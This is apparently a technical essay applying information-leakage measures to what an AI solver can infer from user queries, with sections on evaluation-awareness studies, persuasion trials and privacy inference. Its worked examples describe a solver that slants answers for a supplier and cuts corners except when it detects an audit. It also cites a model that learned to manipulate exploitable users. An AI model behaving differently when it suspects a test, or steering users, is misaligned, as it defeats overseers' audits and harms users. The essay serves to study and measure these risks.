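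*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. When both measures come from the same problem, the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected amount of information.

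### What the solver gains and what users lose

The value of the query to the solver can rise while users get fewer slanted answers. Suppose the slanted answer still gains 1 from most users, but the loss under an audit varies:

| Loss under an audit | Answers slanted without the query | Answers slanted with it | Gain without the query | Gain with it | Worth of the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
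| 2 | all | all | 5/8 | 5/8 | 0 |
| 5 | all | half | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 9 | none | half | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the penalty for an audit is only 2, the solver slants every answer whatever it reads, so reading the query doesn't increase its gain. If the penalty is 5, a solver that couldn't read the query would still slant every answer, but one that can read it answers plainly after long queries. The leakage is 1/4, and because of it half the answers are plain instead of slanted.

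An overseer who raised the loss from 2 to 9 would halve the number of slanted answers but also raise the measured leakage from 0 to 1/2. Anyone who judged the change by leakage alone would think it had made things worse. To measure the harm to users, an analyst has to work out which answer the solver would send to each user and score those answers from the users' point of view.

Raising the loss above 9 doesn't help further, because a short query is never an audit. The auditors could do more by tossing a coin to choose between the two forms. The probability of an audit would then be 1/9 after a short query and 1/7 after a long one. Slanting benefits the solver only when this probability is below 1/10, so the solver would always send the plain answer, and the query would be worth nothing to it.

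The query would still shift the solver's beliefs about audits, but never enough to change its answer. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) states the general rule for problems with finitely many useful actions. Each action is best over a region of beliefs, and if the prior is inside one such region, information that moves it only slightly is worthless.

### Why more options can lower the leakage

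Suppose the solver finds a third answer, with a slant so discreet that no auditor would notice it. The slant is weaker, so it gains only 3/4, but it does so with every user. Without seeing the query, the solver now sends everyone the discreet answer. If it sees the query, it sends the openly slanted answer when the query is short, for a gain of 1, and the discreet one when the query is long. The average gain is then 7/8, so seeing the query is worth 7/8 − 3/4 = 1/8.

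The solver steers more users than before and gains more from doing so, but the leakage has dropped from 1/2 to 1/8. If the discreet answer worked as well as the open one, the leakage would be zero. **A low additive leakage can mean that the solver has no way to exploit the query, or that it can steer people well without it.** An analyst can distinguish the two cases by the prior g-vulnerability, which is 0 in the original example and 3/4 in this one, and should report it alongside the leakage.

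By De Lara's theorem, every possible piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate, parallel one, with the gains from the two added together. Adding the discreet answer doesn't meet this condition, because the solver has to send it *instead of* one of the others. Adding a choice of appendix does, because the solver chooses it as well as an answer. The query is worth 1/8 to the solver that chooses an appendix and 1/2 to the one that chooses whether to slant, so it is worth 5/8 to a solver that makes both choices independently and values the results on one scale.

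A solver that can influence a user in several separate ways can get more from a query than an analysis of any one of those ways would show.

### The same calculation for a doctor

The cancer test that Alvim and colleagues describe has the same structure, with a doctor in place of the solver. The doctor uses the result to decide whether to treat. With a for the prior probability of cancer, 1/125, the gains are:

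| Action | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 2 − a | 1 − a |
| Don't treat | a | 1 + a |

Alvim and colleagues derived these gains mathematically as the ones that make the test most valuable when each action's gain can differ by at most 1 between the two cases. They then interpreted the table as a medical decision in which treatment greatly helps a patient with cancer but is a poor choice for a healthy one.

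Adding the same amount to the gains from both actions for one kind of patient doesn't change the difference between them, so the gain from not treating can be set to 0. Treatment then gains 2 − 2a = 1.984 for a patient with cancer and loses 2a = 0.016 for anyone else. Before the test, the expected gain from treating is 0, because 1/125 × 1.984 equals 124/125 × 0.016. After a positive result, the probability of cancer is about 9.4%, and treatment is worth about 0.172. After a negative result, the doctor does better not to treat, which gains 0. Since 7.66% of results are positive, the test is worth 0.172 × 0.0766, or about 0.0132 per patient.

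The min-entropy leakage is zero, as with the slanting solver. Both the doctor and the solver have an action that isn't worth taking blindly, and both can use what they observe to decide when to take it. Treatment has a large gain in a rare case, while slanting has a large loss in one. The more important difference is that the gains in the doctor's table go to the patient, and the formula doesn't represent who benefits.

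### When the solver chooses what the user learns

So far, the solver has learned something about the user and then acted, but it can also influence the user by choosing what the user learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this kind of influence using the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible.

The judge initially thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. She gains 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 1/2 and acquits if it is below. We assume she convicts if it is exactly 1/2. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time.

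The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones, so the total probability that it points to guilt is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The defendant is guilty in half of those cases, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

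Under a gain function for the judge, the investigation is worth nothing. Before it, she acquits and is right with probability 0.7. Afterward, she acquits in 40% of cases and is right in all of them, and convicts in the other 60% and is right in half of them, so she is still right with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The investigation changes her verdict in most cases without making her more likely to be right. Learning the full truth would have raised that probability by 0.3, to 1.

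Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can benefit whenever the receiver wouldn't take the sender's preferred action by default and a slight change in the receiver's beliefs wouldn't change what the receiver does. The second condition matters because it means bad news doesn't hurt the sender. For example, a judge who already plans to acquit will still acquit if she becomes more certain that the defendant is innocent, so the prosecutor is no worse off.

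A solver would be in the prosecutor's position if it designed the tests that its users run. Suppose 30% of a city's water mains are faulty, and the solver's goal is for the city to replace as many mains as possible. The solver recommends a test that flags every faulty main and 3/7 of the sound ones. If the city replaces any main that is at least 50% likely to be faulty, it will replace 60% of all its mains, even if it knows the test's error rate.

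A more cautious user might replace a main only if it is at least 75% likely to be faulty. This user would ignore a flag from that test, since a flagged main is faulty only half the time. The solver would do better to recommend a test that flags just 1/7 of the sound mains. It flags 40% of all mains, and 75% of those are faulty, so both kinds of user would replace a flagged main.

| Recommended test | Replaced by a user who acts at 50% | Replaced by a user who acts at 75% |
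|---|---|---|
| Flags 3/7 of sound mains | 60% | 0% |
| Flags 1/7 of sound mains | 40% | 40% |

This is a gain function, with tests as the actions and kinds of user as the secret. If both kinds are equally common and the solver can't tell them apart, the second test is best, and users replace 40% of mains on average. If a query reveals which kind of user sent it, the solver can match the test to the user, and the average rises by ten percentage points to 50%. Leakage can therefore make persuasion more effective, because a solver that knows a user's purpose can design evidence to suit it.

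The prosecutor's advantage depends on being unable to distort or hide the result. If the prosecutor could simply assert the defendant's guilt, the judge would have no reason to listen and would always acquit. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) calculates that when the receiver has two possible actions and the world has many possible states, being bound in this way helps the sender for roughly 75% of the preferences the sender and receiver could have.

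The sender doesn't always need to be bound, however. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender that runs experiments and reveals only the results it likes, as a company might with studies it commissions for a regulator. Although the receiver knows the sender can be selective, under a simple condition there is still an outcome in which the sender does as well as if it were bound. This suggests that a solver could persuade users more effectively with tests they run themselves than with assertions alone, and that requiring evidence would not be enough to prevent steering.

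Users in this model know that somebody is trying to influence them and take that into account. The table for the slanted answer doesn't account for such users, because it fixes the effect of each answer in advance. It would be wrong if people changed their habits in response to the solver.

### Where the payoffs come from

Every result here takes as given what Soares and colleagues call the adversary's goals and capabilities. The leakage of 1/2 is what a solver that prefers one supplier's valves would gain from the query. A solver that didn't care about valves would gain nothing in this respect from the same query, and the city can't calculate from the prior and the channel which of the two it has bought.

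Everitt and colleagues start with the objective that developers give a system and ask what the system then has a reason to do. In their example, an algorithm recommends posts to get clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to each user's interests, but not to make the user's clicks more predictable by showing polarising posts. Their diagram of the example has arrows from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over opinions if it can get more clicks by changing them.

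This separates what the solver can learn about from what it can control, which the payoff table combines. The user's purpose exists before the solver answers, so the solver can only learn about it. The value of information applies to this purpose, since Everitt and colleagues define that value only for things that the system's decision doesn't affect. What the user buys depends on the answer, so the solver can control it. To profit from steering, a solver has to know something about the user and be able to change what the user does.

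Whether the solver has an incentive to steer the user depends on its objective. If developers reward it only for correct plans, the plain and slanted answers earn the same reward, so it has no incentive to prefer either. If they also reward it for sales, the slanted answer earns more. A diagram can rule out such an incentive but can't confirm one, because whether it exists also depends on the actual numbers. Even if the incentive exists in training, that doesn't establish what goals the trained system will have.

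This can happen without developers intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a language model trained on simulated feedback learned to identify users it could exploit from clues about their character, even when such users made up only 2% of the total. It behaved normally with most of the others.

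## How much do current models infer, and what does it gain them?

Measuring leakage requires two numbers, the solver's gain before it reads the query and its gain afterward, but many experiments on language models report only the second. For example, if 66% of users are men, a model that guesses users' gender correctly 66% of the time could have done as well by always guessing "man" without reading the queries.

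Experiments also measure what one model does with a query, whereas g-vulnerability is the expected gain of the best possible rule. A model's score is therefore a lower bound on g-vulnerability, and a better model might get more out of the same text.

### Hidden goals in planning problems

In their planning experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan had models name a user's complete goal, and the results show how far apart two reasonable scores can be. The researchers generated 500 problems in five standard domains and deleted one to five conditions at random from each goal. The model received the remaining conditions, the plan the user expected, the true starting situation, and the user's mistaken beliefs about that situation. In the satellite problems, the goals had about five conditions on average, and the model saw about two of them. The last column of the table follows from those averages.

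| Score on the satellite problems | Qwen3.5-27B | A model that only copies the visible conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all conditions named | 74% | about 40% |
| Share of hidden conditions named | 55% | 0% |
| Whole goal correct | 12% | 0% |

More than half of the 74% is therefore credit for copying. The other two scores are roughly consistent, despite the gap between them. If Qwen found each of three hidden conditions 55% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all three about 17% of the time. It actually named all the hidden conditions, with nothing extra, in 15% of cases. The partial and exact gain functions give opposite impressions of the same knowledge because they assign different values to an incomplete answer.

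The exact score is also more sensitive to prompt wording. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the share of whole goals named fell from 12% to 1%, while the share of conditions named fell only from 74% to 73%.

None of these scores measures leakage, because the researchers didn't test whether a model that knows the domain could guess some hidden conditions without the user's plan. Their second experiment comes closer. Each model first asked questions about the goal, and another model, Deepseek, answered as the user. The problems and the scoring stayed the same, so the change in each model's score shows how much the answers helped it.

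The answers raised Gemma-4-26B's share of whole goals from 13% to 42% on block-stacking problems, but lowered Qwen's from 52% to 37% on problems about planetary rovers. An ideal solver would have ignored unhelpful answers, but Qwen added unwanted conditions in 34% of its answers, up from 5%. Deepseek also got some answers wrong, and at other times it listed the hidden goals, which left nothing to infer.

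The set-up limits what we can conclude about real users. Only Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B completed most of their runs, and both are fairly small, with 26 and 27 billion parameters. A program chose the goals and deleted conditions at random. People usually leave a condition out for a reason, such as thinking it obvious, and a solver could use that reason to infer what is missing. The task also doesn't test whether a model can infer why a user has a goal, such as why they want a photograph of a certain star.

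### The need behind a question

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested inference of a different kind of hidden aim. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. The system runs in a simulated town where each character's mood and availability are private, so it has to look them up. It first estimates how far the literal question is from what the user needs, and uses this estimate to decide how many facts to look up. A judge model then scores from 0 to 1 how well the answer covers the unstated need. This score is a gain function with partial credit.

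On 100 questions, a system that only described the visible scene scored 0.22. One that could look up private facts but didn't first infer the user's need scored 0.73, and AURA, which did, scored 0.80. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the facts. All three systems read the question, so the study has no baseline for a system that hasn't seen it. The study compares ways of using the question but doesn't measure how much the question reveals about the user's goals.

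Some of the detailed results count against inferring more. AURA also recommends which facts to look up, and it scored higher, at 0.83, when the researchers removed these recommendations and kept only the limit on how many lookups it could make. AURA helped most with questions about whether somebody was available. It did worse than the system without the inference step on questions that concealed a goal, which are the closest to a solver's problem.

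In a pilot with 25 questions, Li and colleagues also ran a version that was told in advance which facts each question required. It scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for AURA and 0.64 for the system without inference. Perfect knowledge of the need therefore raised the score by 0.22, and AURA achieved about three quarters of that gain. The pilot probably overstates AURA's benefit, though, because AURA's lead over the system without inference shrank from 0.16 to 0.07 on the full set.

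The choice of gain function matters here too, because the judge gave credit for covering the user's need but didn't penalize unsupported additions. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long as those of the system without inference, and human raters who could see the true facts rated them less accurate. The researchers also wrote the questions and used GPT-4o mini both to run the system and to judge it.

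### Personal attributes

Much more evidence exists on whether models can infer who a user is. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The first figure is the expected gain under the identity gain function, and the second is the expected gain under the gain function that allows three guesses.

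Both figures measure accuracy after reading, and neither is compared with a blind guess. Three tries are bound to succeed when an attribute has only two or three possible values, and about a quarter of the labels concerned the author's sex. The figures are also higher because the researchers labelled only the attributes they could work out themselves and dropped the labels they were unsure of. The 85.5% therefore describes people whose attributes a careful human reader could already infer.

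One comparison in the study does show a change in leakage. GPT-4 named the right location 86% of the time on the original text, and about 55% after a commercial tool removed the mentions of places that it detected. Both cases used the same people and scoring, so the blind baseline is the same and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The tool therefore cut the additive leakage that GPT-4 could exploit by about 31 percentage points.

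Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, come closer to a solver's situation because they used what people actually typed to an AI. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Llama-3.3-70B first removed messages in which users stated such things about themselves, then guessed the attributes from the rest.

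The researchers report how many users were in each group and what share of each group the model got right. These figures are enough to work out the leakage under the identity gain function:

| Attribute | Best blind guess | Right blind | Right after reading | Ratio in bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | male | 66% | 76% | 0.2 | 10 points |
| Age bracket | 25–34 | 40% | 52% | 0.4 | 12 points |
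| Country | India | 43% | 81% | 0.9 | 38 points |

The histories reveal a lot about country and only a little about gender. The study's summary makes the improvement on gender look large because it uses the F1 score, which combines how many members of a group the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The F1 score for gender rises from 0.52 for the blind guess to 0.76. The women that the blind guess misses lower its F1 score heavily, but a solver rewarded for each correct guess would still do fairly well with it. F1 is not an average of gains over users, so no ordinary gain function produces it.

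The theory also assumes that the adversary knows the prior and the channel, but Llama had neither. In one run, 124 of its answers named a country outside the study, nearly always the United States or Britain. A solver told that its users came from four countries could replace each of those answers with its best guess among the four, so the true leakage about country is higher than 0.9 bits. Llama also treated technical questions as a sign of a male user and classified 165 of the 360 women as men. A solver for technical problems would receive almost no other kind of question, so the same tendency could make its guesses about gender no better than blind guesses.

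When the model settled on a user's correct gender or country, it needed a median of no more than the first 5% of their history. Age took much longer, with a median of 70%.

Distance-based scores need a baseline as well. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a guesser that sees none of the text, only a sample, under 0.2%, of the numbers that a Qwen model holds in memory after reading comments by 300 synthetic authors. Its estimates of their ages were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for a guesser that always named the median age. The median is the right blind guess because it minimises the average error. With gain defined as minus the error, the additive leakage is the difference between the two averages, about 4.7 years. The text itself must leak at least as much to an ideal reader, since the model computed those numbers from it.

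A solver may also receive its problems from a user's AI assistant. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured what assistants reveal about their users when they write to other people. Each assistant received a file of notes about its user, some of which pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, and handled a routine task, such as booking a hotel. A second model read only the assistant's message and guessed the fact. The measure was the second model's success rate minus its success rate when the notes contained nothing about the fact.

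Even when instructed not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the guesser's success by 21 percentage points with one guess and by 25 with three, although it never named the fact. It revealed the fact through requests, such as one for a refrigerator for medical supplies. A constraint in a technical problem can reveal the problem's purpose in the same way, and here the assistant often added the constraint unnecessarily. Deleting the name of the condition from the notes made almost no difference.

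These figures are close to additive leakage, but they favour the guesser. Huang and colleagues sampled five replies for each case and counted a success if the guesser was right about any of them, so one guess per reply gave the guesser up to five tries per case.

### Recognising a test

For some solvers, whether a request is a test matters more than anything about the user. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and applied it to 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model was shown a transcript up to five times, each time with a different question, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score is the share of answers in which the model called it a test.

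Both teams summarise their results by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. A model that can't tell them apart gets 0.5. Needham's team found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. In the newer study, values ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family.

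Part of this may come from models recognizing who wrote a transcript. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude as less test-like than those written by other models, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

AUROC suits this experiment because it measures only the order of the scores. A question that mentions tests may make a model say "test" more often, but if it raises all the scores equally, their order doesn't change. However, AUROC doesn't measure what a solver gains, which also depends on how common tests are and how harmful each mistake is. A solver has to act on a single request, rather than compare a test with a real request and say which is which.

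In the water network, auditors always send the long form, and other users send it with probability 3/7. A random auditor's query therefore looks more like an audit than a random other user's with probability 4/7 and ties with probability 3/7, which gives an AUROC of 4/7 + 3/14, or about 0.79. That is higher than the weakest models score on real transcripts. But the query is worth nothing to a solver that only has to say whether it faces an audit, and 1/2 to the solver that cuts corners.

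The frequency of tests has just as much influence. Suppose a solver's detector flags 80% of tests and 20% of real requests, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Its worth can be anything from nothing to a good deal:

| Share of requests that are tests | What the solver gains | Worth of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 for saying correctly whether it is a test | 0.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 for saying correctly whether it is a test | 0 |
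| 1 in 2 | 1 for cutting corners on real work, −9 on a test | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 for cutting corners on real work, −199 on a test | 0.39 |

In the third case, an unflagged request still has a 20% chance of being a test, so cutting corners is too risky for this solver. In the fourth, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.25%, which is low enough for the solver to gain by cutting corners. So an AUROC above 0.5 shows that some solver could gain from the difference between tests and real use, but it doesn't show which solver or how much it could gain.

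Turning a ranking into a decision requires a threshold. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, set one for a *probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. Their best probe of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.83. They chose the threshold that maximises *Youden's J*, which is the share of tests correctly identified plus the share of real prompts correctly identified, minus 1.

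That choice implies a gain function in which "test" and "not a test" have the same expected gain before the query. The cancer test with reweighted gains is an example. Its J is 0.90 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.83, and its g-vulnerability rose by a factor of 1 + J = 1.83. A solver for which the two expected gains differ would need a different threshold. With the chosen threshold, the probe that generalised best flagged every prompt in a set of safety tests about insider trading but only 37% of those in a set about lying.

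A probe measures what researchers can read from a model, and the model may not use that information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could separate tests from real use in all six open models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a set of test prompts contained no remark suggesting that the model had noticed the test. Such remarks were hardly more common on the prompts with the strongest internal signal of a test. Strengthening that signal artificially did make them more common, so the signal can affect what a model does. But a gain function scores actions, so a distinction that doesn't change a model's actions adds nothing to its score.

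Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues similarly interpret their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

### Does knowing the person pay?

Trials of personalised persuasion measure gains more directly. The action is a message, and the gain is how far it moves the reader's opinion. If researchers randomly choose which persuaders receive personal information about the reader, the difference in average gain between the two groups is the additive leakage, limited to what those persuaders are able to use.

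*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than the human opponents 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it did about as well as the human opponents.

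This is the best-known evidence that personal information helps a model, but it mainly compares GPT-4 with people. Measuring leakage requires comparing GPT-4's results with and without the personal information. GPT-4 clearly beat the human opponents only when it had the information, but this is weaker evidence of a difference between the two versions than it sounds.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Personalisation moved opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so.

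The benefit could be this small because the same well-argued case persuades nearly everybody. A persuader would then have little use for personal information, just as the solver with the discreet slant had little use for the query. The small benefit would not mean that the people in the experiment were any safer.

In both trials, the researchers supplied the personal facts, so neither tested whether a model could infer them. A model without those facts could still adapt to what the person wrote during the conversation. The measured difference is therefore the value of the supplied facts beyond what the conversation already revealed.

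Personal information is more useful when an approach works on a few people and backfires with the rest. This was true for the model that learned from simulated feedback to exploit 2% of its users, and it is true for a solver that slants its answers and has auditors among its users. We can't learn much about either case from political opinions in a large sample, because a persuader loses almost nothing when a message fails to persuade one reader.

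## What if nobody knows the solver's aim?

In the persuasion trials, the researchers knew the models' aim because they had told the models to persuade people. A solver's designer may not know its aim, and so can't write down a gain function for it. For example, the payoffs for the slanted answer describe a solver that prefers one supplier's valves. A designer would probably remove this preference if they knew about it, and otherwise wouldn't think to include it in a payoff table.

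Even a familiar adversary may find new uses for what it has learned. Alvim and colleagues give the example of somebody's favourite dish, which is fairly harmless information today but could become sensitive if medical researchers linked the dish to a disease.

A designer who doesn't know the solver's aim can still put a limit on what the solver could gain, whatever its aim, and can compare ways of posing a problem under several possible aims.

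### Every measure assumes an aim

A designer who uses a measure that looks neutral, such as Shannon leakage, still assumes an aim, perhaps without noticing. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2016) proved that every non-negative vulnerability measure that is continuous and convex is the g-vulnerability of some gain function. Convexity means that knowing more about where a secret came from never hurts an adversary on average. *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions* (Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks, 2017) illustrates this with people who build passwords around their year of birth. An adversary who knows that a user has this habit will find the password sooner than one who knows only how common each password is overall.

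Convexity is hard to give up. Alvim and colleagues show that, if the analyst averages over queries, convexity is equivalent to the *data-processing inequality*, which means that somebody who alters a query without knowing anything more about the user cannot make it more useful to the solver.

The proof that every such measure has a gain function also shows how to recover the aim from the measure. For a question with two answers, such as whether a request is an audit, the vulnerability is a convex curve when plotted against the probability p of an audit. Because the curve is convex, each point on it has a straight line that touches it there and never rises above it. Each of these lines describes an action, whose gain is the line's height at p = 0 if there is no audit and its height at p = 1 if there is one. For any belief p, the best of these actions has an expected gain equal to the curve's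 height at p.

For Shannon leakage, the curve is minus the entropy. (Adding 1 bit makes it non-negative, as the theorem requires, without affecting differences.) The tangent at p = 1/4 equals −0.42 at p = 0 and −2 at p = 1. These values are log₂(3/4) and log₂(1/4), the logarithmic scores for reporting a 1/4 chance of an audit. The construction therefore recovers the solver that is rewarded for accurate probabilities.

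In a parallel result from economics, Frankel and Kamenica also use axioms to characterise their valid measures of information, each of which corresponds to some decision problem. They prove that these measures are the only payment schemes that never give an informant a reason to delay revealing information.

The theorem does not cover some measures. *A Generalization of Axiomatic Approach to Information Leakage* (2024) extends the theory to adversaries who apply a function f to each gain, average the results and then apply the inverse of f, much as one can calculate a geometric mean by averaging logarithms. If f is increasing, such a solver picks the same action for any given belief as an ordinary solver with gains f(g(w, x)). But its vulnerability is a different number, so the axioms need a more general form.

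The solver's aim is still unknown, but that is no reason to prefer Shannon leakage, which assumes an aim as much as any other measure does.

### The largest possible ratio

A designer who doesn't want to assume a particular aim can take the worst case over all of them. There are infinitely many gain functions, but for non-negative gains the worst case can be calculated with a short sum. Alvim and colleagues call this result the Miracle theorem.

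Start from the formula for posterior g-vulnerability:

V_g(X | Y) = Σ max Σ p(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x)

Let m(y) be the largest entry in the channel's column for query y. Since no gain is negative, replacing C(x, y) by m(y) cannot lower any term. The factor m(y) is then the same for every purpose and every action, so it can move outside the maximum:

V_g(X | Y) ≤ Σ m(y) × max Σ p(x) × g(w, x) = V_g(X) × Σ m(y)

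The ratio of the two vulnerabilities is therefore at most Σ m(y), which depends on neither the prior nor the gain function. The logarithm of this sum is the channel's *min-capacity*, the largest min-entropy leakage the channel can have under any prior. A uniform prior over the purposes always reaches this maximum.

In the water network, the largest entry in each column is 1, so these entries sum to 2 and the min-capacity is 1 bit. Reading the query can therefore at most double the expected gain of a solver whose gains are never negative. It multiplied the gain from choosing an appendix by 1.25 and didn't increase the chance of an exact guess.

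The limit is not just a cautious estimate, because some gain function reaches it for every prior that gives each purpose a positive probability. Alvim and colleagues construct one by making each correct guess worth the reciprocal of its prior probability, scaled so that no gain exceeds 1:

g(w, x) = a / p(x) if w = x, and 0 otherwise

where a is the smallest prior probability. In the water network, a is 1/8, so naming maintenance correctly earns 1/4, naming expansion earns 1/2, and naming a sale or an audit earns 1. Before the query, every guess has the same expected gain, 1/8. The solver's best guess is expansion after a short query and either sale or audit after a long one. Each form contributes 1/8 to the posterior g-vulnerability, so the total is 1/4, twice the original figure. The reweighted gains for the cancer test came from the same construction.

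A solver might also want to know something that the analyst never listed as a secret, such as whether the city is short of money. The query could reveal this indirectly if cities that sell their water networks tend to need cash. Alvim and colleagues cite Cynthia Dwork's example of somebody who knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, and who can therefore learn his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. Alvim and colleagues prove that the channel's limit still holds for such leaks, however the secret and the other fact are correlated, provided that the query depends on the other fact only through the secret. If poor cities also wrote their queries differently for reasons unrelated to purpose, the analyst would need a new channel.

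Issa and colleagues derived the same formula in a different way and called it *maximal leakage*. They assumed that the designer doesn't know which function of the secret the adversary wants to guess, so they used the function that the output makes most easier to guess, measured by the improvement in the adversary's chance of guessing correctly. Kurri and colleagues showed that the formula also covers an adversary who chooses which function to guess only after seeing the output.

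Researchers already use maximal leakage to measure what a query reveals about the person who sends it. In *Weak Private Information Retrieval for Graph-based Storage* (2026), a user wants to download a file from a group of servers without fully revealing which file it is. Each query that a server might receive is more likely under some choices of file than others. Maximal leakage is calculated by taking the highest of these probabilities for each query, adding them up, and taking the logarithm of the sum. Some of the servers receive queries that don't depend on the file, so the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero.

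### The largest possible difference

A limit on the ratio may permit a large gain. If a solver expects to earn $1 million per request without reading the query, a limit of 2 would let it earn another $1 million by reading it.

The theorem also requires non-negative gains, so it doesn't cover many cases of steering. Suppose the slanted answer has a gain of −6 if the request is an audit, instead of −9. Without the query, slanting has an expected gain of 7/8 − 6/8 = 1/8. With the query, the solver slants only after short queries and has an expected gain of 1/2. The ratio is 4, twice the theorem's maximum. Adding 6 to every gain would make the theorem apply, but the limit would be too loose to be useful, because it would allow a rise from 6.125 to 12.25 when the actual rise is to 6.5.

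The difference has a worst case too, but only if something limits the stakes, because it grows in proportion to the gains. Alvim and colleagues require that the gain from any one action vary by at most 1 across the possible secrets. The limit then depends on how far the query moves the solver's beliefs. For query y, that distance is

d(y) = 1/2 × Σ | p(x | y) − p(x) |

where the sum runs over the purposes. It is the total probability that the query shifts from some purposes to others.

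No action's expected gain can rise by more than d(y) when the query arrives, because moving that much probability from the purposes where the action does worst to those where it does best adds at most 1 × d(y). Before the query, the action was worth at most V_g(X), so afterward it is worth at most V_g(X) + d(y). Averaging over the queries gives

V_g(X | Y) − V_g(X) ≤ Σ p(y) × d(y)

In the water network, a short query moves 1/8 of the probability from sale and 1/8 from audit to expansion, so the distance is 1/4. A long query moves the same amount in the other direction. The largest possible difference is therefore 1/4 of the gain range.

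A plausible solver reaches this limit. Suppose it has to choose between two appendices, a demand forecast that only expansion planners can use and a cost table that only auditors and people preparing a sale can use, each with a gain of 1. Either appendix has a 1/4 chance of being useful before the query, and the better one has a 1/2 chance after it. The difference is 0.25 and the ratio is 2, so both are at their worst case.

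Unlike the ratio's limit, this limit depends on the prior. For the cancer test, Alvim and colleagues find that it is 1.66 × a × (1 − a), where a is the share of people with cancer. The limit is about 0.013 when one person in 125 has cancer and 0.415 when half do. With a known prior, the calculation takes only as long as reading through the channel's table. Finding the prior that gives the largest difference can be much harder. Alvim and colleagues prove that, even for exact guesses, deciding whether any prior gives a difference above a set value is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for large channels.

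The designer still has to estimate the stakes. If no answer's value to the solver's operator could differ by more than $1,000 between one kind of user and another, the query is worth at most $250 per request. Setting the $1,000 limit requires much less knowledge than specifying a full gain function, but the limit is still an assumption about what the solver might want. If nobody has thought of the solver's aim, the designer may have no basis for estimating even the range of the gains.

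### Rare queries that reveal a lot

Both limits average over the queries, so they can hide a rare query that reveals a lot. For example, a different query form might include the user's purpose a quarter of the time, whatever the purpose is, and otherwise contain nothing related to it. The largest entry is 3/4 in the column for the uninformative query and 1/4 in each of the four columns for stated purposes. These entries add up to 1.75, less than the 2 for the original short and long forms. The largest possible difference is also lower, at 0.16 instead of 0.25. But a query that includes the purpose "audit" raises the probability of an audit from 1/8 to 1.

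*Pointwise maximal leakage* applies the worst case over gain functions to each query separately. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) introduced it and showed that it comes out the same whether the adversary maximises a gain function or guesses some function of the secret. For each query, the measure is the largest factor by which reading it can raise the expected gain under any non-negative gain function, usually given as a logarithm. If reading y multiplies no purpose's probability by more than k, it can't multiply any action's expected gain by more than k either. The formula is therefore

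log₂ max ( p(x | y) / p(x) )

with the maximum over the purposes.

| Query | Largest rise in a purpose's probability | Pointwise maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Original short form | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Original long form | 1/8 to 1/4 | 1 bit |
| States "maintenance" | 1/2 to 1 | 1 bit |
| States "expansion" | 1/4 to 1 | 2 bits |
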